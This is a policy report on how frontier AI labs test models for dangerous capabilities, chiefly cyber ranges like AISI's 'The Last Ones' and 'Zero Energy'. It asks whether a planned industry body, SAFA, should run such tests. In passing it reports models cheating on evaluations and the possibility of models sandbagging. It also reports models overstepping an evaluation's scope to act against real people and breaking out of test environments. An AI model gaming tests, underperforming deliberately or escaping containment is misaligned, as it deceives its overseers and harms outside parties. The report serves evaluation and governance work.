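# Whether AI labs should test for dangerous capabilities through an industry body of their own

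## How dangerous-capability tests work and who runs them now

Companies that train the most capable AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could cause severe harm. One test might check whether a model can break into a computer network, and another whether it can coach a beginner through the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. The companies mostly choose the tests and decide how to act on the results themselves, though private and government testers also examine some of what the companies release. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body, funded mostly by industry, that would test these "frontier" models before release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since been planning one. According to press reports in September 2026, they had not decided whether it should run tests itself. The answer depends partly on what such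 tests involve and how much anyone can trust the results.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published in April 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, lists the usual subjects as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out by itself. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it. Because these evaluations measure ability, testers often switch off the model's safeguards first. Different tests are needed to find out whether a model is inclined to do harm and whether its safeguards would stop a malicious user.

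### One test from start to finish

Evaluators begin with threat modelling, in which they and specialists in the field describe who might cause a particular harm, how they might do it, and which parts would be hard for them. For example, an intruder who already has a foothold in a company's network might want control of the whole network. Skilled people can already do this in hours or days. A model that could do it alone would put the same attack within reach of many more people.

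Testers then choose tasks to stand in for that harm, since testing the real thing would be illegal or unsafe. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common approaches. The quickest is to compare a new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. In a bottleneck assessment, testers pick a skill that experts think holds attackers back and check whether the model supplies it. The most expensive approach is a threat simulation, in which testers work through a long stretch of the scenario from start to finish. In biology, this can mean giving novices a harmless laboratory task that resembles the dangerous one, letting half of them use the model, and comparing the two groups.

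To simulate network attacks, testers build a network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has one called The Last Ones, an imitation corporate network of about 20 machines in which an attack takes 32 steps from first access to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI also has a separate collection of shorter cyber tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute timed human experts on just over a third of these and relied on expert guesses for the others, so the human times used for comparison are also partly approximate.

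Then the testers have to get the model to show the most it can do. This is elicitation, and it takes up much of the skill in the job. A model straight from the shop, so to speak, may refuse a harmful request, run out of time, or lack a tool that any real attacker would have given it. Testers therefore write better prompts and connect the model to software through which it can act. Some developers keep special versions with fewer refusals, and may train them further in the skill under test. They also decide how much computing the model may spend, which they count in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each run on The Last Ones. At list prices a run of that size cost roughly $85 with two of Anthropic's earlier models, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

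Testers on the range count the steps completed in each run and the number of runs that reach the end. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to reach the end, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the end in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later in May put the figure at 3 in 10. By then AISI had also received a later saved version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 runs in 10. A result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a developer that continues training after the test may release a more capable model than the one the testers saw.

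Testers still have to judge what a score shows. AISI went about as far as the evidence allowed when it concluded from the April runs that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody had gained access to the network. It declined to say whether the model could do the same to well-defended ones, because the range had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms.

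Developers also judge a model against a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which the company requires stronger safeguards or holds back a release. By April 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all published safety frameworks that describe these thresholds and their consequences. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for cyber capabilities and a "Critical" level above it. A model at the "High" level could help with work ranging from complex intrusions to exploits for software flaws that nobody has yet patched, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

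No formula converts 3 runs in 10 into one of these levels, and the Frontier Model Forum counts this step among the hardest parts of the procedure. For biological and chemical weapons, a common rule of thumb is to compare a novice using the model with a human expert. If the novice still performs well below the expert on the key technical tasks, the developer treats the barrier as intact. The rule depends on the judgement that a novice who falls well short of an expert poses no unacceptable risk.

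The release decision comes last and is seldom a plain yes or no. A model that crosses a threshold can still be released, but under different conditions. Some frameworks list the safeguards developers must have in place once a model reaches a threshold, while others call for another assessment with the safeguards working. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners doing defensive work, as Airbus Protect (2026) reports. OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public in mid-November 2026, although it places the model at its Critical level for cyber, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. It relies on safeguards in the public version.

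### Why a low score proves little

A model "passes" a dangerous-capability test when it fails to do the dangerous task, but failing at the task is weaker evidence than succeeding. If the model completes the task and the testers have checked that it did not cheat, they know it has the capability. If it doesn't, they know only that this version, with the tools and budget it was given, did not succeed in the runs they tried.

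Chance explains part of the gap. If a model can complete a simulated attack one time in ten, and each run is independent, ten runs will all fail about 35% of the time. Ten straight failures therefore rule out only success rates above roughly 26%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who can try a hundred times needs a much lower success rate than that.

Poor elicitation is the larger problem because it biases every run in the same direction, so more runs do not correct it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far scores depend on the computing that a test allows. The researchers, most of them at AISI, gave frontier models far larger token budgets than published tests normally do, let them submit answers repeatedly, and had them summarise earlier work when their memory filled up. On a set of research-level mathematics problems,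 raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million raised the average score by 11.7 percentage points, though with a wide margin of error. On one software engineering test, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. More computing does not always help, and a tester cannot tell beforehand whether it will.

In that study's cyber tests, all ten models that took a set of 71 hacking exercises were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The two whose scores had levelled off were the oldest and the newest in the group. McFadyen and colleagues think the older model had probably reached the end of its ability, while the newer one had little of the range left to solve, so a plateau can have either cause. They also found that newer models generally make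 better use of large token budgets, so a test with a fixed, modest budget may understate ability by a growing amount as models improve.

AISI sometimes accepts this distortion knowingly. To compare models over several years, it caps its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens, which it says understates what the models can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that the measure stops working. The cap is sensible for tracking a trend, but it makes the test a poor way to decide whether a model is safe to release. Readers can't tell from the score alone which purpose the test was meant to serve.

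Other causes of a false pass have less to do with computing. The tester may mistake a model's refusal for inability. The model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, so the model fails the chosen task but can help an attacker in a way nobody tested. Two models with different strengths may do together what neither can do alone. After release, people outside the lab keep finding better prompts and tools, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

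How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker. A lone amateur will try the obvious tricks, while an intelligence service has money and specialists and might remove a model's refusals entirely. Testers are supposed to match the relevant attacker's effort, but they have to guess how much that would be. A tester with too little time or money can miss a dangerous capability and report a reassuring result in good faith.

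High scores need checking as well. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to review what a model did before crediting it with a success. The test environment can also have faults. AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberate way in, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a network misconfiguration had given them a better starting position than AISI intended, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. The range was also smaller and tidier than most real company networks. These faults limit how far the result applies to real companies. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same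 range, but that doesn't prove it is safe. AISI treats its scores as minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and a minimum cannot show that an ability is absent.

### Four jobs that go by the name of testing

When people argue over who should "do the testing", they may mean any of four jobs. Different organisations can hold them, and often do.

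First, someone has to write the standard, deciding which abilities matter, what level of each is too much, how hard testers must try to draw them out, and what they must report. McFadyen and colleagues propose some rules for this. Testers should show results across a range of computing budgets, state the test procedure in full, and compare models only at equal budgets. Without common rules, two honest testers can give the same model different scores. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers run and score the same question sets inconsistently.

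Building the tests is separate work, closer to engineering. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. New tests have to be built repeatedly because models become able to solve the old ones. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168.

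Whoever runs the tests needs access to the model, preferably before release and without its safeguards, along with enough computing power and people who know how to draw out the model's full capabilities. They also need to contain the model, because they take on the risk that it will act outside the test. On 3 August 2026 AISI told OpenAI that models from two laboratories had in some cases gone beyond the permitted scope of a routine cyber evaluation. OpenAI says that AISI identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving models from another laboratory. AISI wrote in its incident report that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

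Whoever decides what follows from a test result has the most power in the process. They decide whether the result crosses a threshold, which safeguards the model then needs, and whether the developer may release it. A tester can hand over its findings and have no say in these decisions. With GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI had its own framework for classifying the model. AISI's results became public on 1 December, about two weeks after the release.

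A developer that tests its own model against its own framework does all four jobs itself. The planned industry body could take on one or more of them, and the question still open in September was whether it would do the third, running the tests.

### Who runs the tests today

AI developers run most dangerous-capability tests, as their safety frameworks require. OpenAI, for instance, tests its models on hacking exercises. Infosecurity Magazine reports that their success rate rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November.

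Paid contractors supply expertise and equipment that developers and governments lack or would rather not build. SpecterOps offers ready-made and custom simulated networks through *Cyber Ranges for AI*, and hosts them for customers. Other security firms test models themselves. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but none of its successful attacks were against fully hardened ones.

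METR is the best-known non-profit evaluator. It estimates the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete on their own, measured by how long those tasks take humans.

Government institutes also test models, often before release. AISI does this in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does it in the United States, and they sometimes work together. In late 2024, under earlier names, they published joint evaluations of Anthropic and OpenAI models. Their assessment of a Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

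## The industry bodies that exist or are planned

The leading developers already share an organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up in 2023. It publishes guidance on how to test for dangerous capabilities but appears never to have tested a model itself. Later proposals would give a shared body more to do, and the most ambitious would let it keep a model off the market.

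### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for trade associations. Its member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on its board. The Forum describes its mandates as identifying good safety practices and supporting standards, advancing the science of AI safety and security, and helping companies share information with each other and with governments, academics and civil society. It says it does not lobby.

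Chris Meserole, an AI safety specialist, became the Frontier Model Forum's first executive director in 2023 and still leads it. ExecutiveBiz's *Chris Meserole Named Frontier Model Forum Executive Director* listed his tasks as advancing safety research, sharing knowledge with academics and policymakers, and working out best practices. According to Sumability's *Frontier AI Model Forum Appoints Director, Launches $10M Safety Fund*, the Forum also created a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research, but this is not a standing budget for testing every new model.

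To qualify for membership, a company needs a frontier model, which the Forum defines as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore qualify even if several rivals have released better models within the past year. The Forum chose a broad definition so that more companies could contribute.

Its most recent standard concerns jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. In November 2026 the Forum released version 1.0 of a framework for rating how serious a successful jailbreak is when it defeats a model's cybersecurity safeguards. Business Standard sets out its four factors:

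- capability gain, meaning what restricted ability the jailbreak unlocks;
- capability scope, or how broad and powerful that ability is;
- ease of deployment, which is how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice;
- ease of discovery, which is how easily other people could find and reproduce it.

Developers and security researchers can use the scores to decide which flaws to fix first. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026.

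This work consists of writing standards, and it concerns safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities. The two are related, because scoring a jailbreak's capability gain requires some idea of what the model could do unrestrained. The Forum leaves it to others to find that out, and its guidance on capability assessments likewise leaves the testing to developers.

### A consortium proposed in 2023

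In the Forum's first year, researchers outside the large companies were asking for a more active body. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation of AI developers and third-party evaluators that would coordinate evaluations of frontier models and produce standards based on them.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' main argument was that a central body would simplify coordination. Labs, evaluators and regulators all needed to deal with one another, and each relationship required its own arrangements. With five labs, six evaluators and four regulators, for instance, there are 74 possible pairings across the three groups, but only 15 relationships if everyone deals with a central body instead. They also worried that evaluators were too few and too alike, that they spent their effort in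 the wrong places, and that some had poor incentives or too little independence.

The field of third-party evaluators was small. A list of those known in September 2023 had six names, and it listed frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, as partners of only one, the Alignment Research Center. The centre's evaluations team later became METR.

The proposed consortium would decide which evaluations should come first, delegate them, and handle the accreditation of evaluators, so it would coordinate testing more than carry it out. It would also be international and help organise a joint response when an evaluation found something dangerous. Its scope was wider than that of most later plans, covering harm to financial systems and supply chains as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

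### Hassabis's plan

The current effort began on 14 July 2026, when Hassabis suggested in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States establish a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation funded by the American stockbrokers it regulates and overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hassabis wanted federal oversight of the AI body too.

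Most of the money would come from industry. He wrote that the body would need a lot of it to pay for first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale testing. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board, but he did not say how many or who would appoint them.

The body would first decide which models its rules cover by setting thresholds on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests with comparable scores. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its maker as a "Frontier Lab". The thresholds would apply to models from any country, whether or not people could download them. Models below the thresholds, including most of what start-ups and universities build, would be exempt. The Forum's definition shifts automatically as older models spend a year in use, but this body would have to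 keep updating its benchmarks. Somebody would also have to run them on each new model to find out whether the rules applied.

At first, labs would voluntarily share their frontier models for a review of up to 30 days before release. Hassabis wanted the reviews to cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk fields, and to check whether models acting on their own try to deceive people or get around their safeguards. Once the procedure had been shown to work, the government could make it compulsory, and a frontier model would have to pass before its maker could deploy it in the US. The labs would keep working with the body after release to deal with any critical weaknesses found.

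Thirty days is the maximum, so a lab could offer less. Thirty days is probably enough to run existing tests, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, but not to build new ones, which can take months.

The body would therefore have to build its tests well in advance. Hassabis expected the labs to help write the early versions, because they know the models best. Once the body had enough expertise, it would write its own tests and keep them secret. These held-out tests matter because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, deliberately or not, and the score is then a poor measure of what the model can do elsewhere. Hassabis suggested revising the tests about every quarter at first and dropping those that had become too easy.

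The plan is not entirely clear about who would run the tests. The body would write the assessment procedures and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, the government's large research centres, on tests that bear on national security. Outside auditors would help with assessments. But the body would need "compute resources for large-scale testing", so it is clearly expected to do much of the work itself. With the compulsory pass, it would have a role in all four jobs, from writing the standard to deciding whether a model may go on sale. Hassabis also allowed for it to coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the situation became serious enough.

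### How the federal version stalled

The plan was initially well received in Washington. On 20 July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* judged that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA.

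The companies did not fully agree. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasted Hassabis's plan with that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Amodei's agency could block model releases from the start, whereas Hassabis's body would begin with voluntary reviews and might gain that power later.

Neither version was adopted. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure more to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations may be true, since outside opposition can weaken support for a proposal within government.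 李 adds that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Congress, busy with the November elections, was moving slowly.

So Anthropic, OpenAI and Google carried on without the government. They were already discussing a standards body before 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On that day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. He warned that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction and pointed readers back to his own proposal. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google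 on a body derived from that proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

### What SAFA is supposed to do

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on plans for the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Nearly everything known about its design comes from that report, which relied on unnamed sources, and from other outlets' summaries of it. Stan notes that her publication had not independently verified the report.

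By these accounts, SAFA would turn labs' existing safety promises into specific rules. For instance, a promise to test a model thoroughly before release might become a rule about which tests to run and what to report. SAFA would also write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set the qualifications for outside auditors who examine models or labs. Like the body in Hassabis's plan, it would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment.

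It would also support testing before release, but the summaries differ on what this means. 李 describes support for third-party testing, while ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes help for developers testing their own models. The difference matters because the second arrangement might leave the developer in charge of the testing.

The working group was still discussing whether SAFA should run safety and capability tests itself. Some members doubted that CAISI, which already tests models for the US government, had the resources to keep up, and they wanted tests in addition to CAISI's. 李 reports that the group had not settled how the two organisations would divide the work or whether they would duplicate each other's tests. The published accounts give no indication that the founders had settled on a testing budget or on the access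 to unreleased models that direct testing would need.

This is a retreat from July, when Hassabis had treated large-scale testing as one of the main reasons the body would need so much money. A SAFA that only wrote standards and certified auditors would be closer to the 2023 consortium, though it would still do more than the Frontier Model Forum if it could enforce its standards on its members. But its founders had not set out any enforcement powers, and without a law behind it SAFA could not stop a company that refused to join from releasing a model in the United States. FINRA is often named as the template for SAFA, but FINRA works under a government agency, and SAFA as reported would not.

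The founders also had not decided how membership would work. They did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or the many developers of open models, although SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models reached the thresholds. Meta and the Canadian developer Cohere objected to the project anyway. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical for a different reason, telling reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation.

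The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and then, until June 2026, a senior White House adviser on AI. Others under discussion for senior posts were Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and the investor David Friedberg.

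The group had considered Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for scientific adviser. Barnes founded and runs METR. Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group's list of candidates was provisional, and it had not yet formally approached everyone on it.

### Where things stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, SAFA had no confirmed launch, and there was no public sign that its founders had decided whether it would test models. Meanwhile, the companies had gone back to directing their public appeals at government. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessment, testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in the labs. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios column, reports that Amodei also suggested giving the government authority to block training or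 releases. Also on 30 November, Hassabis backed a British call for a global pact on keeping AI under human control.

These appeals don't rule out an industry body, and Hassabis's original plan needed government power behind it. But the government had supplied little. According to Tam's *United States*, federal policy still relied on voluntary measures led by industry, and bipartisan bills to require evaluations before deployment had not become law.

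CAISI, whose work SAFA would supplement or duplicate, was also in a weak position. The government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) reported in November that its allocation was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

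## The case for a body that runs the tests itself

Hassabis has made most of the public case for direct testing, in a brief argument based on pooled industry money and held-out tests. Some members of SAFA's working group add doubts about CAISI's resources. The other arguments have no advocate as prominent, but they follow from how the testing works.

Many of the plan's well-known supporters have endorsed only the general idea. According to TechCentral, Satya Nadella of Microsoft called Hassabis's text "an important piece", Sam Altman of OpenAI signalled support, and Elon Musk thought it was a good starting point for discussion. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* quotes Hassabis as saying that the other lab leaders agreed "at a high level". These supporters were responding to a plan that included federal oversight, so their support in July does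 not show that they want SAFA to run tests without that oversight.

### Sharing scarce people and computing power

Few people can build a realistic test of a dangerous ability or get a model to perform its best on one. If every lab builds its own tests, these people repeat one another's work. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. If five developers each spent that long on ranges of their own, they would use 25 months of team time, while one team could do the work in five months and then run the tests on everybody's models.

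An industry body would save mostly on staff, because running a finished test is fairly cheap. A tester needs about 300 failures in a row to rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on Zero Energy cost $168, so 300 attempts would cost about $50,000, which a single lab or a government institute could afford. Pooled money matters more for expensive work, such as retraining a model to remove its refusals or running laboratory trials with volunteers.

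The argument assumes that a new body would add to the supply of testers, but it might hire them away from other organisations. SAFA's founders were already looking in the same small field when they considered Barnes and Christiano for scientific adviser. Hassabis expects substantial funding to attract first-rate people. That would help if the body hired them away from building models, but much less if it hired them from AISI or METR.

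Musk goes further on expertise, arguing that officials who don't work at the frontier would struggle to know whether a model should be released (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). AISI's record counts against this as a general rule, since it is a government team and built some of the hardest cyber tests in use. Musk's claim may fit CAISI better. According to ETV Bharat, industry insiders told reporters that CAISI lacked technical expertise as well as money. AISI also tests several companies' models on the same ranges, so a government body can make the same saving if it has enough money.

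### One test for every model

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each assess risk under a framework of their own, as Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak* points out. When two of them report that a model is below a dangerous level, they may have used different tasks, different amounts of computing and different thresholds for danger. A single tester could keep these the same for every model and then judge whether a new one is more dangerous than those already on sale, including rivals' models.

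But testing every model under the same conditions does not guarantee that the test draws out each model's abilities equally well. A set of tools that suits one company's model may hold another back, and a fixed computing budget tends to understate the abilities of newer models most. A common test can therefore be consistent and still underestimate the most dangerous model. The tester could run each model twice, once under fixed conditions for comparison and once with every improvement its developer can suggest. The release decision would rest on the second score, but that score would not be strictly comparable with those of other models.

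SAFA might also get comparable results without running the tests itself. Under the plans Dünya describes, outside organisations would test the models and SAFA would set common criteria for judging the results. This could work well for question sets with an answer key. It is less promising for long simulated attacks, where results depend heavily on a team's skill at getting the model to perform, so two teams could follow the same written procedure and get different results. The argument that a single tester would make results comparable is strongest for these tests.

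### Tests that developers have not seen

Training a model towards a known test is overfitting. In dangerous-capability testing it can push a score in either direction.

Suppose a model can answer 60% of 200 questions about handling dangerous viruses, and half the questions have leaked to its developer. If the developer trains the model on the leaked answers, the model gets all 100 leaked questions right and 60 of the others, and scores 80%. If the developer instead trains it to refuse or fail the leaked questions, it gets only 60 of the others right and scores 30%. In both cases it still scores 60% on the questions the developer has never seen. The 30% score is the more dangerous error, because an attacker who asks a slightly different question can still use the model's full ability.

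This can happen without cheating. A developer may run a known test on many versions of a model during training, fix whatever the test picks up, and release the version with the most reassuring scores. Hassabis's plan would also give labs reasons to seek low scores on the danger tests and high scores on the qualifying benchmarks. High benchmark scores would help them earn the "Frontier Lab" label, which he described to Axios as a "prestige kind of asset".

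Hassabis offers held-out tests as the remedy but doesn't estimate how large the problem is. The tests will be hard to keep secret if the labs help write the first ones, because their staff will remember the questions. Even if the body replaces the questions, the labs will still know which skills the testers consider dangerous, what sort of tasks they use and how they score them, and can train against those too. People will also move between the body and the labs.

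Running a secret test can also reveal it. A lab's unreleased model normally sits on the lab's own computers, so the questions pass through them. The lab could promise not to keep the questions. Alternatively, the body could run the model on its own machines, but it would then have to guard one of the most valuable files the lab owns. Hassabis's suggestion of revising the tests about every quarter would limit the damage. It would also be expensive, because the body would need more than one team to replace a range every three months if each takes five months to build. That expense strengthens the argument for pooling.

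A government institute or an independent evaluator can also keep its tests secret from the labs, and the labs would have no seat on its board. An industry body's advantage is that the labs may tell it more about where to look for dangerous capabilities, but it would have to keep its tests secret from the same companies that gave it its best ideas for them.

### Seeing several companies' models

A tester that sees only one company's models cannot easily tell whether strange behaviour comes from that company's training methods or is appearing in frontier models generally. AISI could make the comparison in August, when it caught models from two laboratories overstepping the limits of the same kind of test. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that models had broken out of test environments, in some cases reaching live systems.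 A body testing all four companies' models might have noticed the common problem sooner, though there is no way to know.

The companies could instead tell one another what they find. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but not their unreleased models, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. Musk's company xAI is not a member. Good incident reports, for which SAFA is supposed to write the rules, would provide much of the benefit claimed in this argument and would cost less. They would not cover problems a company had failed to notice in its own model, which a shared tester could help find.

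AISI's warning shows that a government tester can also examine models from different companies, as long as those companies give it access. In September, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, which Fladgate describes as a first for a major model. An industry body could make submission a condition of membership, which would give it access to every member's models.

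### What developers will show, and to whom

A company may show a regulator as little as possible, because the regulator can punish it for what it finds. A confidential industry body could learn of a problem early and give the lab time to fix it. Supporters can point to June 2026, when researchers at Amazon got past one of the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put that model and Claude Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, but TechCentral reports that the company had to disable both models worldwide overnight. It then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return.

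This seems to have made OpenAI more open with the government, though it might well make another lab hesitate to show a government tester an alarming result. OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment, so at launch it restricted GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, and it released the model publicly after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department, according to Axios. Fear of a regulator can make a company more open when the regulator controls its access to the market.

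Anthropic's refusal to give Mythos 5.1 to AISI does not settle the matter either. Fladgate gives no reason for the refusal. AISI tests models by voluntary agreement and cannot block them, so fear of punishment is not an obvious explanation.

The confidentiality argument also holds only if labs would trust a body that their rivals help fund. They might worry that their trade secrets would leak to those rivals, which is less of a concern with a government tester. Staff who work for none of the labs and an independent board would both help. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent experts, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, to hold most of the board seats.

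Even if the labs trusted it, a confidential body might leave the public knowing less. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in TechCentral that a process limited to the companies solves the companies' problems while letting governments appear to act. The body could publish its conclusions and keep the details private, as long as the labs could not veto publication.

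### Money that arrives sooner

Frontier companies can pay for a testing body without waiting for Congress. Hassabis wanted it running within months because he thought the danger was close. He told Axios in July that within 18 months open-source models could have the cyber abilities that existed then, along with far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones, and that no government would be able to control them at that point. A publicly funded tester that opened in 2029 would be too late on that timetable.

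The Frontier Model Forum set some precedent for quick industry funding when, in its first year, it launched a research fund about as large as CAISI's current annual allocation. But SAFA still had no confirmed launch by early December 2026, although Hassabis had hoped to have a body working by the end of the year. The companies have avoided waiting for Congress but have still been delayed. Faster funding also would not address the danger Hassabis described to Axios if SAFA's first assessments left out most developers of open models, as its founders expected.

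### Who would measure Pachocki's limits

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the labs another reason to want a common tester. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Altman endorsed the proposal. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

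The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not trained on and, at each point, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Its log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and xᵢ is the token at position i. A lower L means better prediction. OpenAI reports an L of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing important mathematical results. If L uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric average of the probabilities given to the correct tokens rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when L is 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to an average probability of about 50%, but he does not know what they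 will be.

An agreement like this needs somebody to check it, because each lab would gain by going slightly past the limit and reporting that it had not, for instance by submitting an earlier version's score. But the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) notes, citing Reuters. Pachocki also set no initial limit or starting date, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026).

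The scores are hard to compare across companies because labs use different test texts and cut text into tokens differently, and a longer token is usually harder to predict. Microsoft got around this by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own test set, with OpenAI's permission and the same way of dividing text. The model scored 0.819. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, as calling that access "a special case". Suleyman suggested measuring bits per byte instead, which divides the total prediction error by the length of the raw text, however a lab cuts it into tokens. The labs would also need a different test set, since OpenAI's consists of its own internal code.

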